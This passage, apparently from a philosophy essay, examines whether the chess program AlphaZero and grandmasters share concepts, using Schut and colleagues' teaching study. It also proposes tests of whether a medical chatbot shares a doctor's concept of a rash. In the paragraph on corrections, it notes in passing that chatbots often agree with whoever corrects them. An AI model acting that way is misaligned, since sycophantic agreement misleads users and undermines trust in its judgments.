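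Most of the directions the researchers found were useless. To identify the useful ones, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the later version on fewer than a fifth of the best moves for a concept, and trained it on positions that exemplified the concept. They kept the concept only if the earlier version then did better on new examples, which removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They also compared how well each remaining direction could be rebuilt from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games, and removed 27.1 per cent of them because these did not seem new.

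Each grandmaster then worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They solved the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
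| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24 out of 51, or from 25 to 47 per cent. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and did worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles would give at least 0.3 by the usual calculation. The gain is therefore less certain than reported, though probably still real.

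It is also unclear what caused the grandmasters' improvement. The researchers had compared the earlier version of AlphaZero with one trained on random positions, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters. They acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves. They think this is less likely because grandmasters look for such moves all the time, and they describe the study as a proof of concept.

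### Whose concept did the players learn?

Suppose the players did learn something specific. In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, inviting Black to attack it with a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens Black's king, which lets White sacrifice the queen a few moves later. Without the pawn's advance, White would be losing. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, the grandmaster went from solving none of the four puzzles for the concept to solving two of the four new ones.

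The player might have acquired AlphaZero's concept, or he might have acquired one of his own, such as PROVOKE A WEAKNESS BEFORE YOU SACRIFICE, that leads to the same move in many of the same positions. Four new puzzles can't show which one he acquired. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what their examples have in common for AlphaZero, so they have no definition of its concept to compare with the player's.

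The theories of content suggest different things to look for. An atomist would ask whether the player and AlphaZero respond to the same property of positions, and would want puzzles in which only one of the two likely properties is present. A strict holist would say at once that they can't share the concept, since AlphaZero examines vast numbers of positions and the player relies on years of human games. On Valente's view, a player who thinks of "whatever idea AlphaZero is following in these puzzles" already has a concept that is bound to match AlphaZero's, even before he solves any of the puzzles, provided there is a single idea behind them. But he has only referred to the machine's concept, as Baptiste refers to Neptune, and the lessons were meant to let him use it himself.

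A better experiment would teach the same concept to several players separately and then test them on positions that none of them had seen. If they agreed with each other and with AlphaZero even on positions where their descriptions of the concept implied different answers, their agreement would be hard to explain without a shared concept. The study couldn't test this because each player learned different concepts.

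### Content that nobody can express yet

If some of AlphaZero's concepts are new, it may be impossible to put them into words. Schut and colleagues point out that any description in ordinary language will make a new concept sound like a mixture of old ones, and that a truly new concept may need a new term. They avoided the problem by teaching with examples. They also measured how one of the concepts related to familiar ones, and found connections with controlling space and recapturing pieces. This helps show what the concept is about, but a player who already knew about space and recapturing still missed the moves.

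Such cases are awkward for Cappelen and Dever, who think that we should interpret machines in whatever way gives *us* the most knowledge. For AlphaZero, this principle seems to favour an interpretation in familiar terms such as space. We can understand that interpretation now, but it doesn't explain what the program detects that grandmasters miss. If the players later mastered the new idea, a different interpretation would give us more knowledge. The content of AlphaZero's state would then seem to have changed because four people had learned something, even though the program itself had not changed.

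Cappelen and Dever could avoid this by counting the knowledge that people *could* gain with enough teaching. The grandmasters' progress would then be evidence about what the content had been all along. But this rules out content that nobody could ever learn. The AlphaZero study can't show whether such content exists, because the researchers kept only what they could teach to another network.

The three standards of success give the most different results for content like this. A player could copy AlphaZero's moves and win every game without understanding why they work. Similarly, a dermatologist might follow an AI system's advice about a group of rashes that the system treats alike but medicine has no name for. If her patients did well, the communication would be perfect by the task standard.

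### Successes that would count for more

Evidence supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely on the first than on the second. Three hundred patients with pale skin are equally likely to produce a clean record whether the chatbot has the doctor's concept or the one that covers only red patches, so they don't favour either. New kinds of case can. Suppose that a chatbot with the doctor's concept would recognise a rash on dark skin 95 per cent of the time, and one with the narrower concept only 50 per cent of the time. If it recognises five in a row, the evidence favours the doctor's concept by a factor of

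(0.95 / 0.50)⁵ ≈ 25

We can therefore learn more about which concept an AI system has from five well-chosen patients than from 300 typical ones. But someone has to think of the rival concept before choosing those patients, and people are better at imagining human mistakes than AI mistakes.

Noticing and repairing a misunderstanding is also good evidence of shared concepts. Suppose a patient with a rash and a numb arm writes "it's spreading", and the chatbot takes her to mean the rash. She then mentions that she can't feel her fingers. If the chatbot points out that she may have meant the numbness and revises its advice, it has distinguished what she meant from its first interpretation. A chatbot that asked "Do you mean the rash?" after every message would catch the same mistake without understanding anything, so we should compare how often a chatbot asks when there is a misunderstanding with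 how often it asks when there isn't.

Some misunderstandings never cause trouble between the two parties. The two programs that used their signals in opposite ways had misunderstandings of this kind, and a new partner exposed them. A clinic could run a similar test by giving the chatbot's summary of a conversation to a doctor who hadn't seen the conversation, and asking the doctor to explain the problem back to the patient. If the patient kept saying "no, that's not what I meant", the chatbot and the patient had understood the problem differently, even though the chatbot's advice was good.

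Another test is whether the two parties agree about what a correction implies. Suppose the doctor discovers that the chatbot missed a purple rash. She and the chatbot could each go back over the 300 earlier records, perhaps from a more varied clinic, and mark the ones that now need a different answer. They have to work separately because chatbots often agree with whoever corrects them. If each marked ten records at random, they would share only a third of a record on average. If they marked nearly the same ten, they would very probably be extending the correction in the same way, not just agreeing about the case that was corrected.

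Success at these tests would also suggest that the chatbot's concept is unlike Baptiste's. He can talk about Neptune as long as his brother is there to fix what he means, but if someone showed him a new point of light through a telescope, he would have to ask whether it was Neptune. A chatbot that classified unfamiliar rashes correctly with no one to ask would have more than a concept of whatever doctors call "rash".
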